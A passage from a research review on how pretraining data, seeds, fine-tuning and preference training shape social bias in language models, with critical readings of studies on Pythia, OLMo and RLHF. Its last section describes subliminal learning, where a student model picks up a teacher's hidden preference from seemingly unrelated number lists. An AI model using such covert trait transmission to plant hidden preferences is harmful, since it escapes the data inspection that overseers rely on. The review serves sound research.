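| 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| 1,050,000 | 55% | 61.1% |
| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the total increase came in the first 10,000 steps, while the model's general command of English was also improving. Across checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are frequent word patterns, so a model picks them up while learning the language. That is plausible, but any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, whatever the cause.

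The first row of the table also shows that 50% is not a neutral score in practice. A model with random parameters has learned no stereotypes, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion and in 57% of those about gender. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so after the adjustment for length it favours sentences whose tokens contain more letters. If two sentences differ only in "Muslim" and "Christian", and each word is a single token, the model prefers the sentence with "Christian" because that word is longer. The religion score rose by 22 points during pretraining, compared with 8 for gender, even though its final value of 43% looks like a slight preference against stereotypes.

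Pythia 1B's score on pairs about race fell from 44% to 26% in the first 64 training steps, then rose to 50% by step 1,000. This fits the finding that language models learn the frequencies of single words first, because a model at that stage would tend to prefer whichever sentence names the more common group.

### Different seeds and different corpora

To see how much chance contributes, Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models from the PolyPythias experiment. These models have 410 million parameters each and differ only in their random seed. To see the effect of the data, they tested 25 DataDecide models with a billion parameters each, which share the same architecture and settings but were each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different data recipe.

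The table compares the standard deviations of the final stereotype scores, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation expected from choosing at random between the two sentences of each pair, which is 50/√n for n pairs.

| Benchmark and kind of bias | Pairs | Ten seeds | 25 recipes | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,677 | 1.21 | 1.77 | 1.22 |
| Gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
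| Race | 508 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.22 |
| Age | 91 | 3.85 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 3.93 | 5.89 |
| StereoSet, all | 2,106 | 0.84 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Gender | 255 | 1.36 | 1.65 | 3.13 |
| Profession | 810 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.76 |

The paper's most striking seed result, a range of 46 to 65% in the scores for physical appearance, is weak evidence that biases about appearance are especially sensitive to the seed. The category has only 72 pairs, so the highest and lowest scores differ by 14 pairs, and choosing at random would produce just as wide a range. The gender scores in CrowS-Pairs varied less than half as much as random choices would, so the ten models must have agreed on many of those pairs.

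Choosing the seed with the best bias score does not solve the problem either, because the seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the seeds' ranking kept changing during training.

Changing the recipe moved the overall scores somewhat more than changing the seed. However, each recipe was trained only once, so chance contributes to the differences between recipes. If changing the seed affected these models as much as it affected Pythia, chance would account for 47% of the variance across recipes on CrowS-Pairs and 54% on StereoSet. These estimates are rough because the two sets of models differ in size and training text. The recipe's clearest effect is on gender in CrowS-Pairs, where the standard deviation across recipes was twice that across seeds. For race, the two standard deviations were almost identical.

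The same comparison helps judge individual recipes. Yahia and colleagues mixed two collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, in five proportions and found that the StereoSet score did not rise or fall steadily as the proportions changed.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% | 56.17% |
| 25% | 61.82% | 57.66% |
| 50% | 61.40% | 58.56% |
| 75% | 63.49% | 58.62% |
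| 100% | 61.92% | 59.15% |

They take this as a sign that mixing has complicated effects. But on StereoSet, the difference between two Pythia runs with different seeds has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so most of the ups and downs could be chance. On CrowS-Pairs, the same five models' scores rise in order.

Filters gave similarly mixed results. One filter kept the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest. On CrowS-Pairs, it raised the score by 3.70 points for a combination of Falcon and Common Crawl text and lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline. The difference between two seeds has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points here, so only the increase is larger than chance usually produces. On StereoSet, the filter raised the score for both corpora, by 2 points and 1 point respectively.

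A stricter filter had the largest effect. It kept only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier for educational text rated highest. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.15% to 52.00%, and the StereoSet score fell by about 2 points. The 7-point drop on CrowS-Pairs is hard to attribute to the seed, even though it is the most extreme result among 25 recipes.

All 25 recipes are large collections of mostly English text that probably contain much the same stereotypes, so the modest differences between most recipes don't show that data matter little. A stronger test would change the stereotypes in the training data.

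### Swapping pronouns late in pretraining

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, ran such a test on four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from a checkpoint shortly before the end, using the same documents in the same order but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The altered text made up the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried the last 21%. Since everything else stayed the same, any difference from the original models must come from the pronouns.

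The stereotype score on the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs fell at every model size, and it fell most in the larger models, which had also started with more bias. The other test, WinoBias, measures how often a model chooses the stereotypical pronoun for a person with a given occupation. That share also fell in every model. In the largest, it dropped from above one half to below, so the model now tended to choose the pronoun that contradicts the stereotype. Performance on LAMBADA hardly declined.

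This is direct evidence that pronoun counts in the training text affect a model's bias. The effect on occupations is less certain, because the swap was one-sided and removed almost every "he" from the text. A model that always answered "her" would score about 50% on WinoBias if half the questions concern occupations associated with women. Part of the fall could therefore come from a general shift towards feminine pronouns, though such a shift cannot explain why the largest model fell below 50%.

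The experiment also limits what one can infer from when stereotypes appear. Yahia and colleagues argue that because stereotypes emerge early and then stay stable, reducing them requires intervening in pretraining. The swap did take place during pretraining, but only at the very end, long after the stereotypes had formed. The BERT models in the MultiBERTs experiment likewise became less biased after some extra training on text with swapped pronouns. A bias that appears early can stay stable simply because later text keeps reinforcing it.

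### After pretraining

Between pretraining and post-training, OLMo 2 goes through a short stage called mid-training, which uses selected text. Its overall CrowS-Pairs score barely changed during mid-training or post-training. In the 1B model, the score was 59.7% after pretraining, 59.8% after mid-training and 59.7% after post-training. During post-training, however, the score fell from 60% to 56% for race and rose from 53% to 58% for nationality.

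Yahia and colleagues also measured how strongly models preferred the stereotype, using the average difference in log probability between the two sentences in each StereoSet pair. They compared three small models, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, before and after post-training, on pairs about gender, race and profession. Only three of the nine changes were clearly different from zero, all of them increases: 8% for gender and 14% for profession in OLMo 2, and 10% for profession in Qwen2.5.

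In a further experiment, the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of the word for the group, which weakened the preference. They then restored the original internal values at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. Values copied from the base model into the assistant restored about as much as the assistant's own values did, and the same was true when values were copied from the assistant into the base model. Post-training apparently left the representation of these stereotypes in place. All of these tests measure the probability of prewritten sentences, but people mostly encounter an assistant's bias in the text it writes.

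### Sentiment towards nationalities

Stereotypes need not involve a particular pair of words. Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, examined whether BERT and its training text are each more positive about some nationalities than others.

For the text, they gathered every sentence that mentioned one of 30 nationalities or ethnic groups from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They hid the group's name and had another model rate how positive the rest of the sentence was. For BERT, they trained a small classifier to detect positive or negative sentiment in its internal representations, using sentences that mentioned no nationality. They then gave it neutral sentences about people of particular nationalities, such as Syrian or Brazilian, and measured how much naming the nationality changed the classifier's output.

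The two measures correlated at 0.59, so the sentiment of the text accounts for about 35% of the variation in BERT. With only 30 groups, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. The table shows some groups that fit the pattern and some that don't.

| Group | Positivity of the text | Shift in BERT's sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Vietnamese | 0.57 | +0.03 |
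| Turk | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Arab | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Nigerian | 0.68 | +0.24 |
| Brazilian | 0.72 | +0.40 |
| American | 0.72 | +0.08 |

"Turk" and "Vietnamese" appeared in equally positive sentences but had very different effects on BERT. One possible reason is that only 7,000 sentences contained "Turk", compared with 39,000 for "Vietnamese" and 1.6 million for "American". Köksal and colleagues say the correlation strongly suggests a causal link. Such a link seems likely, but they did not test for it by retraining BERT on altered text.

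### Diseases and demographic groups

In medicine, researchers can compare a model's associations with both its training text and actual disease rates. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases occurred in the Pile within 50 to 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender categories. They then had models score sentences stating that patients with a given disease usually belong to a certain group. They used ten wordings of each sentence and ranked the groups for each disease by average score.

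They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of groups that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Six groups form 15 pairs, so if 12 are in the same order and 3 are in opposite orders, τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

In models trained only on the Pile, differences between groups matched the counts, regardless of the model's size or architecture. They did not match well with how common the diseases are in those groups in the United States, though only 15 of the diseases had official figures complete enough for this comparison. The models had learned whom people write about in connection with a disease, which can differ from who has it. Post-training did little to correct this.

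The counts contain errors. "White" and "black" often have nothing to do with race, as in "white blood cells", and the team abandoned software that could tell the uses apart because it was too slow for a corpus of this size.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested decisions instead of associations and found less regular patterns. It compared how readily models of several architectures, trained on medical or general web text, prescribed opioids to different kinds of patients. The patterns varied with both the text and the architecture, often unpredictably. Unlike models trained on web text, those trained on the medical corpus prescribed too much for some ethnic groups and too little for elderly patients.

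### Why counts predict some biases better than others

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from noise in the measurements. If the reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that isn't noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the counts × reliability of the bias scores)

If the true correlation were 0.8 and each of the two measures had a reliability of 0.5, a study would observe a correlation of 0.4, and R² would fall from 0.64 to 0.16. Yahia and colleagues correlated single sentence pairs, each with a yes-or-no result. Köksal and colleagues averaged over many sentences for each nationality, and the study of CLIP averaged over many photographs for each word. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the last two studies would find higher correlations even if all the models followed their data equally closely.

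A benchmark can also measure something other than the intended stereotype. When Yahia and colleagues added noise to the word for the group in OLMo 2's gender pairs, the average preference for the stereotyped sentence fell from 0.241 to 0.145. About 60% of the preference remained, even though the noise obscured whom the sentence was about. The noise may not have hidden the word completely, or the stereotyped ending may be more likely in that sentence whoever it describes. In the second case, counts that link the ending to the group should not predict this part of the score.

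Results also depend on which part of the corpus researchers count. For Pythia, Yahia and colleagues used the text from the first 10,000 steps, about 7% of the total, and for OLMo 2 they used a random sample from one of its sources. Rare word combinations are affected most. If two words are expected to occur together twice in such a sample, there is more than a 25% chance that they will occur together either never or at least four times. A count of four gives a PMI that is log₂ 5, or 2.3 units, higher than a count of zero, with no difference in the underlying text.

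How early a model starts to follow the corpus counts also depends on the kind of association. Stereotypes follow the counts after only 2,000 steps, possibly because a faint association is enough to make a model prefer one sentence to another. Answering a question correctly takes more than a faint association. In another experiment with the Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues tested arithmetic and general knowledge, and found that accuracy became related to how often the relevant numbers or names occurred in the training text only after 65,000 steps, and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

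A model trained in several stages can even shift in the opposite direction from the corpus counts. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, examined the example conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 3. Most of the 15 occupations they studied appeared there mainly in connection with men. Yet fine-tuning on these conversations more than doubled the odds that a worker in the model's stories was a woman. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the conversations overall, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the change.

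## What instruction tuning and preference training do to pretrained bias

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, in which the base model learns from example requests and answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model moves towards the proportions in the examples. In preference training, which comes next, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Copying the proportions in a dataset does not minimise the loss at this stage, so a slight preference among the raters can greatly change the outputs.

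### How a slight preference grows

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, that predicts raters' choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the share of raters who prefer the first should be 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so if the first scores 0.1 higher, 52.5% should prefer it.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A penalty of strength β discourages it from moving away from the reference model, which is a copy of the model from before this stage. Suppose only two answers are possible and the reference model gives the first a probability of q. The aim is to find the probability p that maximises

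p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂ − β [ p ln (p/q) + (1 − p) ln ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p equals q and grows as they separate. Setting the slope to zero gives

ln [ p/(1 − p) ] = ln [ q/(1 − q) ] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

With any number of answers, the best probability for each is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) credit this result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023).

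The formula divides the reward difference by β, so a weak penalty magnifies that difference. The table starts from a reference model that gives one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40%, and the reward for the first answer is 0.1 higher.

| Penalty β | Factor applied to the odds | New share of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 92% |
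| 0.02 | 148 | 99.6% |

At β = 0.05, if 52.5% of raters prefer the first of two answers, preference training raises the model's probability of giving that answer from 60% to 92%. If 52.5% prefer the second, the probability of the first falls from 60% to 17%. Preference training can reverse the model's existing majority because it adds to the log odds, whereas a low sampling temperature multiplies them and can only exaggerate that majority. If raters are indifferent, the probability stays at 60%, so preference training does not remove a bias that raters overlook.

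Preference training could increase the share of a model's stories that are about women even if raters weren't thinking about gender. This would happen if the model's stories about women were slightly warmer and raters liked warmth.

### When the minority answer disappears

Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, the best strategy is always to give the highest-scoring answer. In Xiao and colleagues' example, 51% of raters prefer one answer, and the trained model never gives the other. The penalty prevents this, but it also carries over the reference model's preferences. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the final odds are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds. If the reference model gives one answer 99% of the time and 70% of raters prefer the other, the trained model still gives the first answer about 98% of the time. An answer with zero probability in the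 reference model stays at zero, however much people like it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse, and it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the conditions that cause it in two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since each additional word lowers the probability of the whole answer.

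This limits what the result implies for social bias. Two long stories about nurses can differ enormously in probability even if both nurses are women. The share of stories in which the nurse is a woman is a sum over a vast number of possible stories, so it can stay moderate even when one story in almost every pair is far more probable than the other.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that the optimal model would match the reward model's preferences exactly. This made OPT-1.3B produce nonsense, because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the reward encouraged them too. A second version applied the reward only to answers to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. Its mismatch with the reward model was 29% smaller than with ordinary RLHF for Llama-2-7B and 41% smaller for OPT-1.3B. A method that succeeds by this measure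 reproduces the raters' preferences, including any stereotypes they hold.

Later work describes a similar loss of variety but does not isolate the penalty as its cause. A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the loss to post-training data, which can lead a model to portray a group in only one way. Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, found that GPT-4 represented dominant religions and castes far beyond their share of the population, even when prompts encouraged diversity. They describe a "winner-takes-all quality" that goes beyond the likely skew of the training data. But OpenAI has not published those data, and a finished model's outputs cannot show whether pretraining, post-training or sampling produced the excess.

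### From the corpus to the assistant in OLMo 7B

Open models let researchers compare bias after each stage of training. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) followed 220 occupations from Dolma, the pretraining corpus of OLMo 7B, through three versions of the model. The first was the base model. The second, SFT, added supervised fine-tuning on the Tulu 2 collection. The third, Instruct, added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model but aims for the same optimum as RLHF.

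For each occupation, the team took 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned it. They then had the models write more than 3 million texts, using 23 prompts and four decoding settings. Their main measure was the distance between the share of female words and an even split, averaged over occupations, so 0.25 corresponds to a typical split of 75:25. The table also shows women's share of the generated texts minus their share in Dolma, in percentage points.

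| | Dolma | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from an even split | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Women's share relative to Dolma, all occupations | 0 | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0 | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Life and social science | 0 | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Construction | 0 | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | 0 | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

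The first row alone is misleading because Dolma and Instruct are equally far from an even split, but in opposite directions. In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words, whereas Instruct wrote mostly about women in most occupations.

The post-training data offer a possible explanation. Tulu 2, with 61% male and 39% female words, was less skewed than Dolma. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. DPO moves a model towards whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, so it can increase the share of women even when both sets favour men. Thaler and colleagues did not test this by retraining on altered pairs.

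### Whether the base model amplified its data

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplified the bias in Dolma. However, they measured bias differently in the training data and in the model's outputs. They counted words in single sentences in Dolma, but for the outputs they classified whole texts and discarded any that contained both male and female words.

Discarding texts that mix male and female words can make bias look amplified. Suppose a text contains two gendered words, each with an independent 25% chance of being female. Both are female in 6.25% of texts and both male in 56.25%. Without the mixed texts, women's share is 6.25/62.5, or 10%, although the model chose female words 25% of the time. Real texts usually keep to one gender when they describe one person, so the true distortion would be smaller, but 8.5 points would be enough to explain the whole fall.

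Counting sentences can also make Dolma's descriptions of workers look more gender-balanced than they are, because "The mechanic phoned her" counts as female whatever the mechanic's gender. Applying the same rule to documents of similar length on both sides of the comparison would be a fairer test. Without that test, the evidence that pretraining amplified the bias is weak.

The comparison between the base model and SFT has a different problem, because the prompts also changed. The base model completed openings such as "The plumber is", while the tuned models answered requests to describe a person with a given job. The new wording could explain some of the increase in the share of women. SFT and Instruct answered the same prompts, so the further rise of 16.6 points between them is much better evidence that training had an effect.

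Decoding settings made little difference. Thaler and colleagues compared plain sampling to sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and to two methods that discard unlikely words. Decoding setting and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share for every model. The lower temperature may still have exaggerated the majority within each occupation. The regression could miss this effect because increases in women's share in some occupations would partly cancel decreases in others.

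### Levels and ordering

Post-training can raise the share of women a model writes about in every occupation without changing how the occupations rank by that share. If the reward for writing about a woman were the same in every occupation, preference training would add the same amount to the log odds of a woman in each one, and data bias would predict those log odds as well as before.

Gadhia and colleagues found roughly this pattern in OLMo 3. They generated stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify, with the base model and with the model after each of three successive training stages: fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. After these stages, the odds of a female protagonist were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times the base model's. An occupation with 50% women in the base model's stories would therefore reach about 70, 73 and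 76%.

Most of this increase came with fine-tuning. The later stages added less, and their confidence intervals overlap so much (1.65 to 4.65 for DPO, for example) that their separate contributions are uncertain. In OLMo 7B, by contrast, women's share rose more between SFT and Instruct than between Dolma and SFT. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on the model and the preference data. The base model's prompt also differed slightly in Gadhia and colleagues' experiment, though much less than in Thaler and colleagues'.

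The differences between occupations were far larger than the differences between stages. Across all four versions of OLMo 3, the odds of a female protagonist were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but only 0.006 times as high for carpenters. When the share of female protagonists is 1%, tripling the odds raises it only to about 3%. Male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a female protagonist after every stage. For most other jobs, the base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would suggest, and post-training widened that gap.

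However, these odds ratios cannot show that the ordering stayed exactly the same, because the regression behind them assumes that each stage has the same effect on the log odds in every occupation. The results for OLMo 7B suggest that the effect varied. Judging by the distances from an even split, women's share rose from about 13% in the base model to 68% in Instruct for computing jobs, and from 7% to 27% for construction. The odds therefore rose about 14-fold in computing but only about 5-fold in construction. Thaler and colleagues also report that women's share in Dolma correlated strongly with their share in the base model's outputs, but only moderately or weakly with their share in the tuned models' outputs.

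Post-training thus changed both the order of the occupations and the level in OLMo 7B, although manual jobs stayed near the bottom. Because the 15 occupations range from carpenters to secretaries, Gadhia and colleagues could easily see the extremes persist but would be less likely to notice changes in the middle.

### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

None of these comparisons separates the influence of the pretrained model from that of the fine-tuning data, because each model had only one set of fine-tuning data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two by fine-tuning OLMo-7B and another language model, T5-11B, separately on Tulu 2 and on Flan, a large collection of language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds.

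The study examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, and only a few of its 32 tests involved social groups. In the anchoring test, for example, the model had to choose what percentage of a budget to allocate, and one version of the prompt first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the normalised difference between the answers with and without the misleading element, on a scale from −1 to 1.

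Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's bias scores as a point in space and used the silhouette score to measure how well different groupings separated the models. The silhouette score is near 1 when groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretrained model, 0.028 by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 at random. The biases therefore followed the pretrained model more than the fine-tuning data, but even 0.104 indicates heavy overlap. A comparison of Llama-2 and Mistral models that other developers had fully fine-tuned gave the same result.

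The random seed had a moderate effect, and some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so a single fine-tuning run is an unreliable guide to a particular bias.

Two features of the design favour finding that bias comes from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Heavier fine-tuning might have overridden more of the pretrained models' bias patterns, although the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models make this less of a concern. The two pretrained models also differ in both architecture and training text, so the experiment supports the claim that biases originate in pretraining, but not the narrower claim that they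 originate in the pretraining data.

It also shows why a base model's score may not predict the assistant's. One test measured whether a model accepts a logical argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. Most of the models kept these opposite directions after the exchange of data, so pretraining had apparently left a difference that the base models' scores did not show. In Yahia and colleagues' experiment with internal values, the base model and the assistant were nearly interchangeable, which likewise suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of what a model has learned in place.

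### How the people are described

A model can include more women in its outputs without changing how it portrays them. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b write biographies and character profiles for 63 occupations without specifying a gender. On average, women appeared more often than men, and more often than in American labour statistics. This increase did not occur in blue-collar jobs such as plumber and carpenter, the kind of work in which OLMo 7B changed least. Women's share also exceeded the labour statistics in jobs that women already dominate, so the models did not simply move towards equality.

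The researchers then identified the words that distinguished texts about women from texts about men in the same occupation. To see whether these words were stereotyped, they compared them with the words the models used when a prompt asked for a woman or a man. Even when the prompt did not specify a gender, the models' descriptions of women resembled those they wrote when asked for a woman. Mickel and colleagues list "compassionate" and "empathetic" among the typical words, along with "inspiration", which earlier research on female entrepreneurs had criticised. On average, the resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o-mini wrote about women more often.

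The method selects words that differ between the genders, so it measures the direction of the differences but not how much of each text they affect. Mickel and colleagues infer from the high share of women that developers had intervened, but they could not compare the wording before and after post-training because all three models had already been through it.

Gadhia and colleagues could make that comparison in OLMo 3. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women were more varied in content than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Fine-tuning increased the variety for men by 0.99 standard deviations but for women by only 0.27, so the stories about women became less varied than those about men, by about 0.5 standard deviations. They remained less varied after the later stages. When the model chose the gender itself, fine-tuning did not put women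 at this disadvantage.

Post-training can change the share of women, the ordering of occupations by that share, and the wording separately. In the OLMo models, pretraining established the broad ordering, with manual jobs among the most male, and post-training preserved the extremes while raising the share of women in most jobs. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the rise in OLMo 3, while in OLMo 7B the clearest evidence is for preference training. The wording could become less equal even as women appeared more often, so a count of female protagonists is a poor measure of whether post-training has reduced a stereotype.

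## Forecasting a model's bias from its training data

Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in a certain profession as often as American labour statistics record them. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) list as an open problem what share of the training pictures of that profession should show women. They write that setting the training share equal to the target does not work, and that no current training method gives the desired result.

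They hope researchers will first learn to predict a model's properties before training ends, then to correct a run that is going wrong, and finally to design training that reliably produces a chosen property. The question about professions is a design problem, but answering it requires prediction, since the developer has to know what each training share would produce.

### Why the target share is the wrong share

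Imagine a generator that follows a simple rule:

log odds of a woman in the outputs = a + b × log odds of a woman in the data

Here b measures how strongly the generator exaggerates a majority, and a is a constant shift toward men or women that it adds for every profession. Suppose the target is 30% women, a = 0 and b = 2. If 30% of the training pictures showed women, about 16% of the outputs would. To reach the target, the developer would need 40% women in the training data. If the generator also halved the odds of a woman in every profession, the developer would need 48%.

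The calculation is easy once a and b are known, but they depend on the whole system, not just the data. The network's depth, the guidance strength and the wording of the prompts can all change them. A developer could keep these fixed and estimate a and b from an earlier model, but the forecast would still be rough. In Stable Diffusion, co-occurrence explained about 64% of the variation between words in the share of women. If those shares have a standard deviation of 30 points, the typical error for a single word is 30 × √0.36, or 18 points. The estimate also comes from comparing different professions in one model, so it may not hold when someone changes the pictures of one profession and leaves the rest of the data, including its indirect links, unchanged.

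The developer could instead train the model, measure its bias, adjust the data and train again, but each attempt would require a full training run. OpenAI avoided the problem in its image generator DALL-E 2 by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues object that this leaves the underlying bias intact.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, offer a mathematical way to work backwards from the desired model to the data. They estimate how much a property of the model changes when one kind of training example becomes slightly more common, and call this the susceptibility. For one property and one kind of example,

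change needed in the data = desired change in the property / susceptibility

When there are many properties and many kinds of example, the susceptibilities form a table, and a matrix calculation replaces the division. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the method sped up or delayed the formation of a circuit that continues repeated sequences. In a bracket-matching task, it changed which of two equally accurate algorithms the models tended to learn. The theory covers small changes in the data, and Wang and Murfet did not apply it to social bias.

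### The same data, different learners

A share of women is visible in the data, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pick up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that isn't made up solely of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. The student often names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

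Nief and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They fine-tuned with LoRA and varied its rank, which determines how many added weights LoRA trains. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

| LoRA rank | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

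The same kind of data therefore lowered the preference at one setting and raised it more than fivefold at another. The preference also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why the student follows the teacher when both start from the same model. The argument is easiest to see for a single training step. Let g(x) be the gradient of the model's output for an input x, which measures how the output responds to each parameter. The teacher's parameters differ from the original model's by a small change, d, so its output differs by about g(x)·d. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters change by

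student's change = η × [ g(x)·d ] × g(x)

Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

student's change · d = η × [ g(x)·d ]²

A square is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, d. If d made the teacher favor owls, the student's step will tend to do the same, though possibly by a tiny amount. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient, so the product can be positive or negative. Real students take many steps and learn from sampled words, so the result suggests how they will behave but does not guarantee it.

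Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between such models, using small Pythia models and many fine-tuning settings. It compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the animal preference. The table shows how many students gave the preferred animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

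| How the student's base model differs from the teacher's | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference when the student learns from numbers. It gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next word.

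Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. This preserved 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. So in some models, much of the signal is in how often each number appears. But a reader can't tell from a table of those frequencies which animal the student will prefer.

Researchers disagree about how widespread the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all the weights, whereas Tang and colleagues still observed it in one small Pythia model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain why the effect depends on the model. The teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, the values a model computes as it processes text, and the student learns a similar vector.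 Different models represent the same concept with different vectors. Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to the untrained student and measured how often the student named the teacher's preferred animal. Across 16 animals, this measure predicted fairly well which preferences Qwen would pick up in training (a rank correlation of 0.75). But calculating the vector requires the teacher's instruction, which someone who has only the training data would not know.

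### Passing the data through the model first

Since the same data can affect two models differently, a forecast should take account of the model that will learn from them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do this without any training, in a task they call Data2Behavior. They run the training examples through the base model, record its activations at the last word of each example, and average them. Then they ask the base model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and alter its activations in every layer:

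new activation = original activation + α × average activation for the training data

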